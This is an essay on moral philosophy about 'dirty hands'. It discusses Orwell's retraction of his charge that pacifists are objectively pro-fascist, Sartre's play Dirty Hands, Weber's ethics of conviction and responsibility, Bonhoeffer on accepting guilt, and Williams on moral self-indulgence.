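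Orwell thought motives mattered when Woodcock questioned his own. He answered that his colleagues at the BBC included bitterly anti-British Indian leftists, who broadcast because they knew what a fascist victory would do to India's chances of independence. He asked why Woodcock had not tried to find out what Orwell was doing before accusing him of bad faith.

### The column of 8 December 1944

By the end of 1944 Orwell was asking himself much the same question, and he gave up the argument in *Tribune*. The blog post *Orwell Repudiates "Pacifism Is Objectively Pro-Fascist"* (2010) reprints the passage. He wrote that he had been collecting political pamphlets for years and was struck by how dishonest they were, whichever party produced them. Each writer put forward a "case" and ignored any fact that did not suit it. Orwell singled out the habit of disregarding an opponent's motives, and said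 that its key word was "objectively".

Orwell fairly described the argument that pacifists "objectively" aid the Nazis by obstructing the war effort, and that any personal hostility they have to fascism is irrelevant. "I have been guilty of saying this myself more than once", he wrote. Communists argued the same way about Trotskyists, the followers of Stalin's exiled rival Leon Trotsky. They accused Trotskyists of being conscious agents of Hitler. When someone pointed out how unlikely this was, the Communists argued instead that criticism of the Soviet Union helped Hitler, and that Trotskyism was therefore fascism. Once convinced they had shown this, they usually went back to accusing the Trotskyists of deliberate treachery.

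This explains why Orwell called the habit dishonest. When asked for evidence of what someone intends, the accuser gives evidence of effects, then behaves as if he had proved the intention. Orwell had done something like this himself in 1942, when he moved within a page from what pacifists did for Germany to how they felt about it.

His other objection was practical. People who disregard motives, he said, find it much harder to foresee what others will do. He imagined a German secret agent approaching a pacifist whose job gives him access to important military information. Whether the man sells his country will depend on whether he is secretly pro-Nazi. Until then, the two kinds of pacifist might have had exactly the same effect on the war, by signing the same petitions and refusing the same call-up. They act differently here because, as Orwell pointed out, even very misguided people can sometimes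 tell what their actions will lead to. A pacifist who honestly hates fascism may not believe that his leaflets help Hitler, but he can't fail to see that handing over military secrets would.

So the third premise is true of what someone has already done but misleading about what he will do next. That difference would matter to a government that wanted to keep spies out of sensitive jobs. Orwell said it was important to discover which individuals were honest, and that the usual blanket accusation made this harder. He blamed the atmosphere of hatred, in which people could not bear to admit that an opponent might be both honest and intelligent. He thought it had helped to make the political predictions of his time remarkably unsuccessful.

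In his own case the hatred seems to have eased a little before then. Woodcock (1954) says in *Recollections of George Orwell* that he and Orwell became friends in the latter part of 1944, mainly through a shared concern for civil liberties.

### What he kept

In the December column Orwell still believed that a few pacifists were "inwardly pro-Nazi", and he did not become a pacifist or say that pacifists had no effect on the war. The next year he wrote in "Notes on Nationalism" that a minority of intellectual pacifists seemed to be motivated by hatred of western democracy and admiration for totalitarianism. The Dish's *Orwell Now* (2001) reprinted the passage eight days after the attacks of 11 September. Orwell had noticed that younger intellectual pacifists directed their disapproval almost entirely at Britain and the United States, and that as a rule they condemned violence only when western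 countries used it in their own defence. Motives are hard to establish, but this is a much better way to judge them than his argument of 1942, because a man's silence about one side's violence is some evidence against his claim to oppose all violence.

One can also still claim that a particular pacifist helped Germany, but the accuser has to show it for that person and that act. Orwell reported that the Duke of Bedford, another contributor to *Now*, had gone to Dublin early in the war and got, or tried to get, a draft of peace terms from the German Embassy. Whether this helped Hitler depends on whether anyone with influence in London took the terms seriously. A pacifist who persuaded dockers to leave a convoy unloaded would clearly have helped Germany, however much he hated fascism. The accountants in the fens are harder to judge, because their refusal may have lost the army some clerks but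 gained the country some farmland, and one would have to know how much useful digging they did.

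## Sartre's Dirty Hands and Weber on political responsibility

*Dirty Hands*, the play from which Walzer took his phrase, is by the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre and opened in Paris in April 1948. In it, a party official called Louis plans to kill a rival who has proposed a deal with the government. Asked whether the rival has sold out, Louis replies that he doesn't know or care, because "objectively he is a traitor". An English version appears in Sartre's *No Exit and Three Other Plays* (1989).

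The play is set in Illyria, an invented East European country that is fighting the Soviet Union on Germany's side. By March 1943 three groups are struggling over its future: the Regent's fascist government, an underground movement of liberals and nationalists called the Pentagon, and the Proletarian Party, made up of Communists and Social Democrats. Hoederer, one of the party's leaders, expects Germany to lose and wants to share power with both of the other groups after the war. The party's committee votes four to three to let him negotiate.

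Louis, who was on the losing side, turns to Hugo, a rich businessman's son in his early twenties. Hugo works on the party newspaper and is tired of writing while his comrades die. Louis wants him to take a job as Hoederer's secretary and open the door one night to three gunmen. Hugo thinks this is beneath him and insists on doing the killing himself. When his wife Jessica searches his suitcase, she finds a revolver and twelve photographs of Hugo as a boy.

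During the negotiations Hugo is about to shoot when a bomb goes off outside. His comrade Olga has thrown it because he is taking too long. That night Hugo argues with Hoederer about the deal. The next morning Hoederer, who knows why Hugo is there, turns his back on him to pour coffee. Hugo can't bring himself to fire, and Hoederer takes the gun away and offers to help him grow up. Hugo goes out to think, comes back to find Hoederer kissing Jessica, and shoots him.

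Two years later Hugo gets out of prison and tries to tell Olga why he killed Hoederer. He doesn't think he was jealous over Jessica. Perhaps he thought Hoederer's offer to help him had been insincere, but the most he can say is that he opened the door. Olga has until midnight to judge whether the party can use him again or should have him shot. She decides that it can, but tells him that the party has since adopted Hoederer's policy on Moscow's orders and now honours Hoederer as a hero who had only been too early. Hugo decides that Hoederer must have died for his policy and not because of a kiss. He refuses to go back to work for the party and kicks open the door to the gunmen.

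### Hoederer's case against purity

Hoederer plans for the party to join a coalition as a minority. Whoever governs Illyria after the war will have to take harsh measures, and he wants the other parties to take the blame for them. He thinks that within two years the country will ask his party to try governing. If the party took power alone when the Soviet army arrived, he says, the peasants would hate it as a party of foreigners, and a revolt would overthrow it once the army left.

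Hugo can't accept sharing power with the people who shot his comrades, or lying to the party's members about it. Hoederer accuses him of being afraid to dirty his hands. He says that purity is an idea for a yogi or a monk, and that intellectuals use it as an excuse for doing nothing. He says his own hands are dirty up to the elbows, and asks whether Hugo thinks anyone can govern innocently.

If nobody can govern without doing wrong, then a person who insists on never doing wrong can't govern or help anyone else to. A monk can live with that, since he never set out to change society. Hugo did, so he has to get his hands dirty or admit that he cares more about staying clean than about what he joined the party to do. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the party should make this particular deal. Hoederer also believes the much stronger claim that all means are good when they are effective.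 A union organiser who lies to the police but never to her own members has given up on purity without accepting that claim.

Hoederer then says that if the talks fail, the Illyrian army will go on fighting the Russians and hundreds of thousands of men will die. Hugo answers, with difficulty, that you can't make a revolution with flowers, and that if there is no other way, "so much the worse". Hoederer tells him, "You don't love men, Hugo. You love only principles." Hugo more or less agrees, since he is interested in people for what they can become. Hoederer says he loves them as they are, with all their filth and vices, and that a man like Hugo is fit only to be an assassin.

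The complaint about the soldiers is much better than the complaint about doing nothing, which hardly fits Hugo, since he has come prepared to kill. He is willing to shoot a man but is disgusted to see him negotiate with the Regent's son. He is dangerous to people because he will kill for his principles and let others die for them. This has little bearing on George, who declines to make weapons but would not kill the man who offered him the job. It doesn't fit Jim well either, since he may refuse to kill one captive while caring a great deal about all twenty.

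### What Hugo says about lying

Hugo objects to compromise on practical grounds as well as out of disgust. He predicts that a party in coalition with its enemies will have to defend measures it opposes, and that nobody will understand why. The most committed members will leave and the rest will lose the political faith they have only just acquired, so the other parties won't need to destroy it. Hoederer calls this babbling and says that people who won't take chances should stay out of politics. But both men are making forecasts, and they disagree about which risk is worse.

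Hugo also objects to the lies themselves. Everyone lied in his father's house, he says, and he couldn't breathe until he joined the party, where even the humblest member could trust the others and knew why he was ready to die. Hoederer replies that the party has always told lies, and that no army tells each soldier about its operations hour by hour. The comparison isn't very good, because a soldier who hasn't heard about tomorrow's attack still knows which side he is on, whereas Hoederer would be misleading members about whom they would govern with.

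Hoederer's better reply is that lying comes from a society divided into classes, so people will end it by abolishing classes, using whatever means they have, rather than by refusing to lie. Hugo asks why anyone would fight to liberate people he thinks so little of that he stuffs their heads with falsehoods. If the party wants workers to run their own lives, then leaders who decide what workers may know have already given up part of what they were fighting for. Members also can't correct their leaders' mistakes if they don't know about them. Hoederer could still be right that saving a hundred thousand lives justifies a few lies, but he would have to weigh this loss against the lives saved.

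Hugo is not well placed to complain, since he poses as Hoederer's loyal secretary while telling him that he never lies to his comrades. His picture of an honest party was also wrong from the start, because Louis lost a vote and then secretly arranged a murder. Still, the ending confirms some of his fears, since the party has killed a man over a policy, adopted it and deceived its own members about it.

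Hugo's death does nothing for those members, who will probably never learn why he died. He wants the killing to have had a reason, and two years later he gives it one. This looks self-regarding, though he also seems to want a better death for Hoederer, whom he had come to love. If Hugo can't tell why he fired, critics should be careful about claiming to know why a stranger refuses to dirty his hands.

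### Whose side the play takes

The French right welcomed the play as anti-Communist, and the left attacked it for the same reason. When a film version came out in 1951, Communists threatened the cinemas that showed it. Sartre successfully sued the producers of *Red Gloves*, a 1948 Broadway adaptation, because he feared it had become "a vulgar, common melodrama with an anti-Communist bias". So he evidently didn't think he had written an anti-Communist play, though that alone doesn't show that he sided with Hoederer against Hugo. Some scholars have read the play as an implicit victory for Hoederer, and others have seen Hugo as a model Sartrean hero.

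No theatre in a socialist country staged *Dirty Hands* until November 1968, when a Prague company put it on a few months after the Soviet-led invasion. In the play, Hoederer explains how people feel about a government that a foreign army has forced on them, which that audience would already have understood.

### Weber's two ethics

Some thirty years before Sartre's play, the German sociologist Max Weber described two kinds of political actor who resemble Hugo and Hoederer in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). He gave it for the student union in Munich, when Germany had lost the First World War and was in the middle of a revolution. Weber did not share the excitement that many of his listeners felt about the revolution.

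Weber distinguishes an ethic of conviction, which an older English translation calls an "ethic of ultimate ends", from an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God. Weber's example is a syndicalist, a kind of revolutionary trade unionist, who is unmoved by proof that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and leave his own class more oppressed. If things turn out badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid. He feels responsible only for keeping the flame of protest alight.

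Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the results he could foresee. He has no right to assume that people are good, so he has to allow for their ordinary failings and can't blame them when they behave as people usually do. Weber says that a politician who doesn't resist evil by force is responsible for its victory, which is close to the doctrine of negative responsibility that Williams attacked. But Weber applies this only to politicians. He respects people who live like St Francis in everything, and thinks that anyone who wants to save his soul should stay out of politics.

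Weber noticed that people who preach love against violence often suddenly call for one last violent deed to end all violence, and Hugo resembles them even more than he resembles the syndicalist. He never preached against violence, but he hopes to keep his party pure by shooting one of its leaders.

Weber would give Hoederer only limited support. He held that no ethics can tell us when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means, so he could not have accepted that all effective means are good. He also shared some of Hugo's worries about what happens to a movement. A leader who wants to establish justice by force needs followers, and he has to reward them with revenge and a feeling of righteousness as well as with power and spoils. What he achieves then depends more on their motives than on his own, and after the victory they easily become ordinary office-seekers. Weber also called vanity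 the politician's daily enemy, because it tempts him to enjoy power for its own sake and to worry about the impression he makes, so he did not think that only the pure are vain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands objects that Weber's contrast is too stark. People who hold some absolute prohibitions aren't indifferent to consequences, since their ethics includes more than prohibitions, and people who reject them may care about things other than consequences. A pacifist nurse might always refuse to carry a rifle and still work out carefully which of the wounded to treat first. The entry also argues that Weber exaggerated how central violence is to politics, though understandably, given when he was writing.

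### "Here I stand"

People who use Weber against idealists often leave out a passage near the end of his lecture. Weber says that nine out of ten of the conviction politicians he meets are windbags, intoxicated with romantic sensations. He then describes a mature person who feels responsible for the consequences of his actions "with heart and soul", and who at some point says, in Luther's words, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Weber finds this immensely moving, and thinks anyone who is not spiritually dead could find himself in that position. He concludes that the two ethics supplement each other, and that only someone who has both can have a calling for politics.

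This is surprising, because Weber had earlier called the two ethics irreconcilably opposed. Perhaps he means that a person can combine them even though no principle does. He says that nobody can prescribe when to follow one and when the other. The politician he admires has considered the consequences of his refusal and doesn't blame them on anyone else. Jim could refuse in this way if he told the captives' families that he knew nineteen of them could have lived, that he would have to answer for it, and that he still could not shoot.

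The families might think this no better than squeamishness, and Weber doesn't argue that Jim would be right. He says only which refusals deserve respect. But his account does rule out the common accusation that a person who refuses like this has forgotten the consequences.

### Not caring about results and disputing them

Hoederer limits his charge in a similar way. When Hugo says that other party members oppose the deal too, Hoederer answers that they belong to his tribe. They think the talks are badly timed, he says, and in other circumstances they would be the first to start them. He accuses Hugo of clinging to purity because Hugo is making the deal a matter of principle. So even on Hoederer's account, a person can oppose a dirty bargain because he thinks it will turn out badly, without caring about clean hands.

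Weber's syndicalist would be harder to dismiss if he disputed the forecast. He might say that strikes which failed at first had won concessions years later. Weber would then have to argue about the effects of strikes and could not just call the man indifferent to results. Weber did argue about effects with the pacifists who wanted soldiers to throw down their weapons. He thought that a peace without gains for anyone would have discredited war, because every nation would have asked what the fighting had been for. Instead, he argued, Germany had become unable to resist, the victors had profited, and people would come to blame the peace. A pacifist could challenge any of these claims. Comfort's warning that Britain would turn fascist was also a prediction that people could dispute.

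Weber even supplies an argument idealists could use. In a passage at the end of the lecture, which Harper's Magazine's *Weber on the Political Vocation* (2008) reprints in German, he compares politics to boring slowly through hard boards with both passion and a sense of proportion. He adds that all historical experience confirms that people would not have achieved what was possible if they had not kept reaching for the impossible. If so, someone who refuses a realistic compromise may sometimes do more good than the people who accept it. But he may also be wrong about what will happen, in which case others will suffer for his mistake.

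Hugo could have disputed Hoederer's figure of hundreds of thousands of deaths. He was in the room when the Regent's son said that the government could not make a separate peace and promised only that its troops would fight "without undue zeal". Hugo might have asked how many lives such a vague promise was likely to save. Instead he accepted the figure and said "so much the worse". It was only then that Hoederer told him he loved principles and not men.

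## Bonhoeffer on accepting guilt for the sake of others

Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German Lutheran pastor, shared Hoederer's suspicion of people who love principles more than human beings, though he came to it through his beliefs about Christ. He helped found the Confessing Church, which resisted Nazi control of German Protestantism. In 1940 his brother-in-law Hans von Dohnanyi brought him into the Abwehr, German military intelligence, where several officers were secretly working against Hitler. Officially Bonhoeffer was gathering information through his church contacts abroad, but he used his trips to tell church leaders in neutral countries about the resistance. In 1942 he helped his colleagues get fourteen Jews from Berlin to Switzerland with forged papers identifying them as Abwehr agents. The Gestapo arrested him in April 1943, and the SS hanged him two years later.

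This work involved a great deal of lying. Puffer (2019) points out in *Three Rival Versions of Moral Reasoning* that Bonhoeffer was inventing travel diaries for his intelligence reports while writing about lies and guilt in his *Ethics*. He worked on that book from 1940 until his arrest and never finished it. His friend Eberhard Bethge published the manuscripts after the war, and scholars still disagree about how well they fit together.

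### The four parts of responsible action

Bonhoeffer thought of a responsible life as an answer to the life of Christ. In *In jedem Fall schuldig* ("Guilty in any case"), Schliesser explains that for Bonhoeffer the two sides of such a life are being bound to God and other people and being free, and that each side has two parts.

The first part is acting in the place of others, in German *Stellvertretung*. First Things' *Deputies* quotes Bonhoeffer's example of a father, who is not an isolated individual because he works, intercedes, fights and suffers for his children. Bonhoeffer says the same of statesmen and teachers, and even of someone who lives alone. If he is right, a father can't decide what to do by asking only how to stay innocent, because his children will live with the result. But most adults, unlike small children, don't need someone to act for them. A statesman who thinks of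 himself as the nation's father may treat citizens as Hoederer treated his party's members. *Freedom, Responsibility, and Moral Agency*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, likewise argues that acting in the place of others is more ambiguous than Bonhoeffer supposed, and less suited to being a basic principle of social ethics.

The second part is attention to the real situation. A responsible person considers what he can do in that situation and what will probably result, instead of just applying a principle. This view is close to Weber's ethic of responsibility, but Bonhoeffer did not think a realist should accept whatever succeeds.

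The third part is *Schuldübernahme*, the willingness to take on guilt, and the fourth is the freedom of the act. No law or order authorizes what the responsible person is about to do. He has to decide without that protection, and he leaves the judgement to God.

The conscience of someone who accepts guilt for others will usually object. Bonhoeffer describes conscience as a call to be at one with oneself, which sounds much like what Williams meant by integrity. But Bonhoeffer noticed that people can find this unity in very different things. A National Socialist, for example, finds it in Hitler. In his view, a Christian should find it in Christ, who took on guilt for others, so a Christian's conscience can allow him to do the same. Bonhoeffer therefore agreed with Luther that nobody should act against his conscience, but he thought a conscience could become freer.

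### The murderer at the door

Bonhoeffer is harshest on people who try to act responsibly without becoming guilty. In a passage quoted in This Side of Sunday's *Bonhoeffer on the 'sinless-guilt' of Jesus* (2015), he says that they put their personal innocence above their responsibility for other people, and so become "even more egregiously guilty". Schliesser describes this as a choice between guilt and guilt, since someone who fails the people he is responsible for is guilty too.

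A utilitarian could agree that Jim would be guilty if he let twenty people die, but thinks that Jim does nothing wrong if he shoots. Bonhoeffer's reasoning implies that Jim would then be guilty of killing a man. Bonhoeffer's reason for calling the guilt of refusing *deeper* is that the refuser puts himself first and can't see it. This claim about motive fits a Jim who is thinking about his own record, but not one who refuses because the man in front of him has a right not to be shot.

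Bonhoeffer takes his main example from Immanuel Kant. In a 1797 essay, Kant imagines a murderer who comes to a man's door and asks whether the man's friend, whom he is chasing, is inside. Kant says that the man may not lie even then, because truthfulness is a duty owed to everyone. He adds that if the friend has slipped out and the lie sends the murderer to where he is, the liar can be held to account for the death. Bonhoeffer finds Kant's conclusion grotesque. He thinks that a man who tells the murderer the truth has let his conscience become self-righteous, and that he ought to lie for his friend's sake and take the guilt on himself.

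Nearly everyone agrees with Bonhoeffer that one should tell the lie, but it is less clear why the liar should be guilty of anything. Benjamin Constant, the French writer whom Kant was answering, held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and a murderer hunting his victim doesn't seem to have one. Jim's case suits Bonhoeffer's purpose better, because the captive Jim would shoot has done nothing to lose his claim not to be killed.

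Bonhoeffer himself seems to have had second thoughts about accepting guilt. In an unfinished essay on truthfulness that he wrote in prison, a teacher asks a boy in front of the class whether his father often comes home drunk. The father does, but the boy says no. Bonhoeffer thinks the boy's answer contains more truth than a confession would have, and he blames the teacher for the lie. Puffer argues that the idea of taking on guilt was a "short-lived thought experiment" which Bonhoeffer criticised and reworked in later manuscripts, and that it was not his basis for joining the plot against Hitler. Other scholars see much more continuity in the *Ethics*.

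### "After Ten Years"

At Christmas 1942, nearly ten years after Hitler took power, Bonhoeffer wrote an essay for Dohnanyi, Bethge and Hans Oster, a senior Abwehr officer in the conspiracy. According to Beliefnet's *The Lonely Resister* (2000), one copy was hidden under the roof shingles of his parents' house. In the translation Broadleaf Books published as *After Ten Years*, he asks who had stood firm under the Nazis and describes the kinds of decent people who had not.

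In Bonhoeffer's account, reasonable people thought they could repair things by being fair to every side, but the opposing forces crushed them. The fanatic trusted in the purity of a principle, but he was like a bull that charges the cape instead of the man holding it. The man of conscience had to decide alone, and evil took so many respectable disguises that he settled for "a salved conscience instead of a good conscience". He never understood that a bad conscience can be healthier than a deceived one. The man of duty did as he was told and left responsibility to whoever gave the order, so in the end he would "have to do his duty also to the devil".

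Others withdrew into private virtue. Bonhoeffer says that such a person must shut his eyes and mouth to the injustice around him. In another translation, in *Who Can Resist Temptation?*, Bonhoeffer (1942) writes that only self-deception lets such a person avoid "dirtying his hands with responsible action". Bonhoeffer adds that what the person has left undone will torment him, or else he will become a terrible hypocrite. This criticism is aimed at people who keep quiet. A pastor who resigned and said publicly why would also have kept out of the regime's work, but he would not have kept quiet.

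Bonhoeffer is just as worried about someone much more like himself, who values a necessary act above a clean conscience and will give up a barren principle for a fruitful compromise. He agrees to something bad to prevent something worse, and may no longer see that the supposedly worse thing would have been better. George could make this mistake if he took the laboratory job to keep out his rival and then congratulated himself on it for ten years.

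For Bonhoeffer, the person who stands firm is ready to sacrifice his reason, principles, conscience, freedom and virtue when God calls him to act. Bonhoeffer gives no method for recognising the call, but he says that a responsible person asks how the next generation is to go on living, rather than how he can get out of the situation heroically. He thinks the young can usually tell whether someone has acted merely on principle, because their future is at stake.

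### Limits on the guilty act

Bonhoeffer has in mind extraordinary emergencies, when a person can't meet his responsibilities without breaking a law he still accepts. Puffer lists killing, lying and seizing property in war among his examples. Bonhoeffer doesn't give people general permission to do wrong for good ends.

For Bonhoeffer, the law stays in force even while someone breaks it. In "After Ten Years" he accepts that every historically important act oversteps some limit, but he thinks it matters a great deal whether the agent treats the limit as abolished or knows that he is incurring guilt. Overstepping the limit can be justified only by restoring it as soon as possible. He writes that the basic laws of life in common will tolerate "a very brief, singular" and necessary breach, but will sooner or later destroy anyone who turns necessity into a principle. Dohnanyi worked towards such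 a restoration by collecting evidence of Nazi crimes for a court to use after the war.

Bonhoeffer says in the *Ethics* that necessity may justify the agent before other people, and his conscience may clear him in his own eyes, but before God he can only hope for mercy. Schliesser mentions two further limits: nobody has to take on more guilt than he can carry without breaking, and whatever the agent does has to be compatible with loving God and his neighbour. Bonhoeffer never demanded that others follow him into the resistance, so he could not have accused every Christian who stayed out of it of keeping his hands clean.

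### Without Christ or forgiveness

A reader who doesn't believe in God can accept a fair amount of this, including that we are responsible for other people, that refusing to act does not by itself make anyone innocent, and that an act can be wrong even when someone ought to do it. Walzer makes the last point about his politician without mentioning Christ.

He will have more trouble with Bonhoeffer's claim that *everyone* who acts responsibly becomes guilty. Bonhoeffer infers this from the belief that Jesus took on everyone's guilt, and Schliesser, who is sympathetic to him, calls the step from Christ to human conduct not entirely unproblematic. Christians believe that Christ did nothing wrong and carried the guilt of others, whereas a man who kills for a good cause acquires guilt of his own. This Side of Sunday notes that *Schuldübernahme* can mean either of these, which makes the step look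 easier than it is. Without the theology, the claim seems false. A mother who sits up all night with a sick child acts responsibly for someone else and has done nothing to feel guilty about.

The other difficulty is forgiveness. Bonhoeffer believed in a God who asks people to risk a responsible act and forgives those who become sinners by it. An unbelieving Jim could ask the dead man's family to forgive him, but not the dead man. He would have to live with what he had done, and he would be strongly tempted to persuade himself that it had not been wrong. A believer who counts on forgiveness beforehand, on the other hand, may do wrong more readily. Bonhoeffer knew of this danger, and in *Discipleship* (1937) he had attacked "cheap grace", his term for forgiveness without repentance.

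Even a believer could follow Bonhoeffer's account out of concern for himself. Bonhoeffer writes that people show genuine guiltlessness by sharing in the guilt of others for their sake. Someone who lied to the murderer in order to be guiltless in this higher sense would be as preoccupied with himself as Kant's truth-teller. Bonhoeffer would say that this person had missed the point, since taking on guilt in Bonhoeffer's sense requires selfless love.

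### Who may claim an emergency

Suppose a police officer tortures a prisoner because he believes the man has planted a bomb. The officer says that torture is always wrong, but that this was an emergency, that he did it only this once and for the sake of others, and that he leaves the judgement to God. He has said everything Bonhoeffer asks for, even though there may never have been a bomb.

Bonhoeffer's limits work better against institutions. A government that trains interrogators and writes a torture manual has plainly turned necessity into a principle. The limits would also rule out George's laboratory job, since years of salaried weapons research are neither brief nor a one-time act. But Bonhoeffer's own double life lasted more than two years, and presumably his only answer could have been that the emergency lasted as long.

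The handbook chapter on moral agency argues that Bonhoeffer has an important account of responsibility *for* others but a thin one of how the agent answers *to* them. God may know whether the officer was honest, but the prisoner and his family need someone on earth to check. Bonhoeffer does say that necessity justifies a person in the eyes of other people. This could help, because other people can ask for evidence of the necessity. A court could ask what the officer knew about the bomb and whether he had tried anything else. In practice, Bonhoeffer did not decide alone. He says that he reached the conclusions in "After Ten Years" together with a circle of like-minded people. This is some protection against one man's delusions, though not much against a delusion that the whole circle shares.

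### His part in the plot against Hitler

Many people find Bonhoeffer persuasive because they think he gave up his pacifism and joined a conspiracy to kill Hitler. Mark Thiessen Nation, Anthony Siegrist and Daniel Umbel challenged this account in *Bonhoeffer the Assassin?* (2013). Frick's (2015) review quotes their thesis that Bonhoeffer's theology did not change fundamentally after 1932, so it is "highly unlikely" that he was involved in any attempt on Hitler's life. They conclude that he never tried to justify one in writing. Patheos' *Bonhoeffer and the Conspiracy* summarises one of their main arguments, that Bonhoeffer left no written evidence of taking part in a plot to kill. This is weak evidence that he took no part, because he would hardly have written such a thing down when his essay had to be hidden under a roof.

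DeJonge (2013), reviewing *Bonhoeffer the Assassin?* for The Christian Century, replies that no scholar claims Bonhoeffer was an assassin, only that the resistance planned to kill Hitler and that he approved. DeJonge notes that the book relies on the historian Sabine Dramm, who thinks Bonhoeffer's practical contribution to the conspiracy was modest, but rejects some of her other conclusions. The theologian Roger Olson, in Patheos' *Was Dietrich Bonhoeffer a Would-Be Assassin?*, agrees that his role was remote and was mostly travelling to talk to church leaders. But he points out that anyone who denies that Bonhoeffer condoned the killing has to doubt Bethge's clear testimony. Bethge was one man remembering a friend, but few people were better placed to know. Bonhoeffer probably knew of the plans and approved of them, but had little to do with carrying them out.

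Whether Bonhoeffer's argument about guilt is sound doesn't depend on how he lived. But Plough's *Was Bonhoeffer Willing to Kill?* observes that people use his name as decisive support for just war, and someone who does that is relying on his life at least as much as on his reasoning.

People also invoke Bonhoeffer in current politics. The American writer Eric Metaxas, author of a popular biography of Bonhoeffer, compared his country's churches with the German churches of the 1930s in *Letter to the American Church* (2022). In October 2024, shortly before the release of an American film subtitled *Pastor. Spy. Assassin.*, relatives of Bonhoeffer and scholars of his work publicly protested that Christian nationalists were misusing him, and the relatives criticised Metaxas by name. Both sides admire Bonhoeffer but disagree about whether the United States is in anything like the emergency he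 faced, a question his writings can't settle.

Schliesser reports that European Protestant churches also quoted Bonhoeffer in their joint statement on the war in Ukraine, which includes his sentence that everyone who acts responsibly becomes guilty. That sentence doesn't settle whether a government should send weapons, because Bonhoeffer thought that people who fail to act become guilty as well.

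## Williams on when a refusal is self-indulgent

Bonhoeffer said that people who refuse to become guilty put their own innocence above other people. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, first published in 1976, Bernard Williams asked what must be true of someone for such an accusation to be fair. He had already answered the charge of squeamishness by then, having published the cases of George and Jim three years earlier. He granted that some people who refuse are morally self-indulgent, but denied that refusing to do what utility requires makes a person self-indulgent.

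### A reliable choice

Williams starts with a case in which refusal is hard to defend. He assumes what he calls a reliable choice, in which it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that the outcome will be worse, in utilitarian terms, if the agent doesn't do some detestable thing.

Philosophers on both sides tend to deny that such choices occur. Utilitarians point to side effects that make the detestable act less useful than it looks. Williams complains that they seldom say how probable these effects are, and that a clear-headed utilitarian would have to ignore many of them in any actual case. Opponents of utilitarianism ask why anyone should expect a man who makes threats to keep his promises. Williams calls this a cop-out as a general argument, because giving in to a threat sometimes works.

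The argument about promises fails for Jim. Suppose he shoots one captive and the captain breaks his word and kills the other nineteen. Twenty people die, just as they will if Jim refuses. If *p* is the probability that the captain keeps his word, Jim can expect to save 19*p* lives by shooting, which is a positive number unless *p* is zero. Williams accepts that the more horrible an act is, the more likely its good result has to be, but Jim can't escape his problem just by pointing out that the captain may be lying.

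Williams suspects that both sides mistakenly look for consequences to justify their feelings about these acts, when those feelings don't come from thinking about consequences.

### The virtuous utilitarian and the great Tristan

So the refuser knows that the result will be worse. Calling him self-indulgent adds something to the complaint that he chose wrongly only if it attributes to him a motive that non-utilitarians would also dislike.

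Acting against utility for moral reasons is not enough to justify the charge of moral self-indulgence. Williams imagines a man who is killed while bravely doing what he takes to be his duty, in a project a utilitarian would have told him to avoid. He may be rash or foolish, but nobody would call him self-indulgent on that evidence.

It isn't necessary either, because someone can be self-indulgent while acting for the general welfare. Williams's example is a man who, for utilitarian reasons, abandons someone who depended on him. To fill this in, suppose he had promised his brother money for the rent and gives it to famine relief instead. We might become suspicious if he didn't seem to care much about the people he was helping. The suspicion is that he cares less about other people than about himself caring about them, and that his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian moves him more than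 the famine or his brother does. Not knowing the people he helps wouldn't be enough to justify this suspicion, since a man can honourably work to protect future people from radiation.

This is what Williams means by reflexive concern. A utilitarian can suffer from it too, although many people assume he can't because he counts himself as only one person among millions. He can be very pleased with himself for taking that view.

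Reflexive concern can replace non-moral motives as well as moral ones. Williams contrasts a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan, her doomed lover in medieval legend. The first man would presumably give her up if she were better off without him, whereas the second might find that this spoiled the part. Selfishness can be reflexive too, when a man acts from a conception of himself as someone who takes what he wants. Williams says this is unlikely to be nicer than ordinary selfishness but "has a chance of being a bit grander". He wouldn't call the self-styled Tristan or the reflexively selfish man *morally* self-indulgent, because neither is acting from a moral motive or a substitute for one.

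### Pleasure in one's own generosity

A person can think about his own virtue without being self-indulgent. He may notice that he is being generous without that being his reason for acting. Williams thinks such thoughts help with some virtues, perhaps including courage, and get in the way of others. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, gives the example of modesty. Someone moved to act modestly by the thought of his own modesty is showing false modesty.

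Or suppose someone asks himself what a generous man would do, and then does it. Williams finds this an odd way to deliberate, typical of an early stage of moral development, but he doesn't call it self-indulgent, because the man is thinking about some ideal person's generosity rather than his own.

According to Williams, a self-indulgent person lacks self-esteem. He no longer thinks mainly about what is needed. His thought "focuses disproportionately upon the expression of his own disposition", and he takes pleasure in the idea that he will have expressed it. A generous person may also take pleasure in what he does, but his pleasure is in how things will be afterwards, for instance that his brother will keep the flat.

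Williams thinks a person's motive affects what he does as well as how he feels about it. If a friend is moving house, someone who wants to help her will carry boxes, while someone attached to his own generosity may buy her an expensive dinner instead.

Williams doesn't say how much self-regard is disproportionate. He admits that people may need some of this self-esteem to acquire and keep virtues, and that it isn't at all easy to tell which motive is operating, in oneself or in anyone else. If so, many decent acts are probably a little self-indulgent, and the accusation should be that the refuser thinks about himself too much, not that he does so at all.

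Williams does accept one kind of evidence about self-indulgence, which is how much the person sacrificed. The man who died for a foolish cause seems less self-indulgent partly because he himself gave up so much. Someone who mainly wants to think well of himself can usually find a way that requires less sacrifice. A person can still admire himself for making a sacrifice, but Williams thinks a large one makes this less likely.

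Only what the refuser himself gives up counts as evidence of his sincerity. George gives up a salary, which is some evidence that he is sincere, but his wife and children lose the same money without having chosen to. Jim would lose almost nothing by refusing, though he would have to live with the memory. That isn't evidence that he is self-indulgent, because the captain has given him no way to refuse that involves a greater sacrifice of his own.

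### Integrity as a motive

Williams had defended George in terms of integrity, so a critic could say that George turns the job down to keep his integrity, which sounds like a clear case of reflexive concern. According to Queloz, Williams later agreed that it would smack of moral self-indulgence if George and Jim acted on thoughts about their own integrity, but he denied that people need such thoughts to show integrity.

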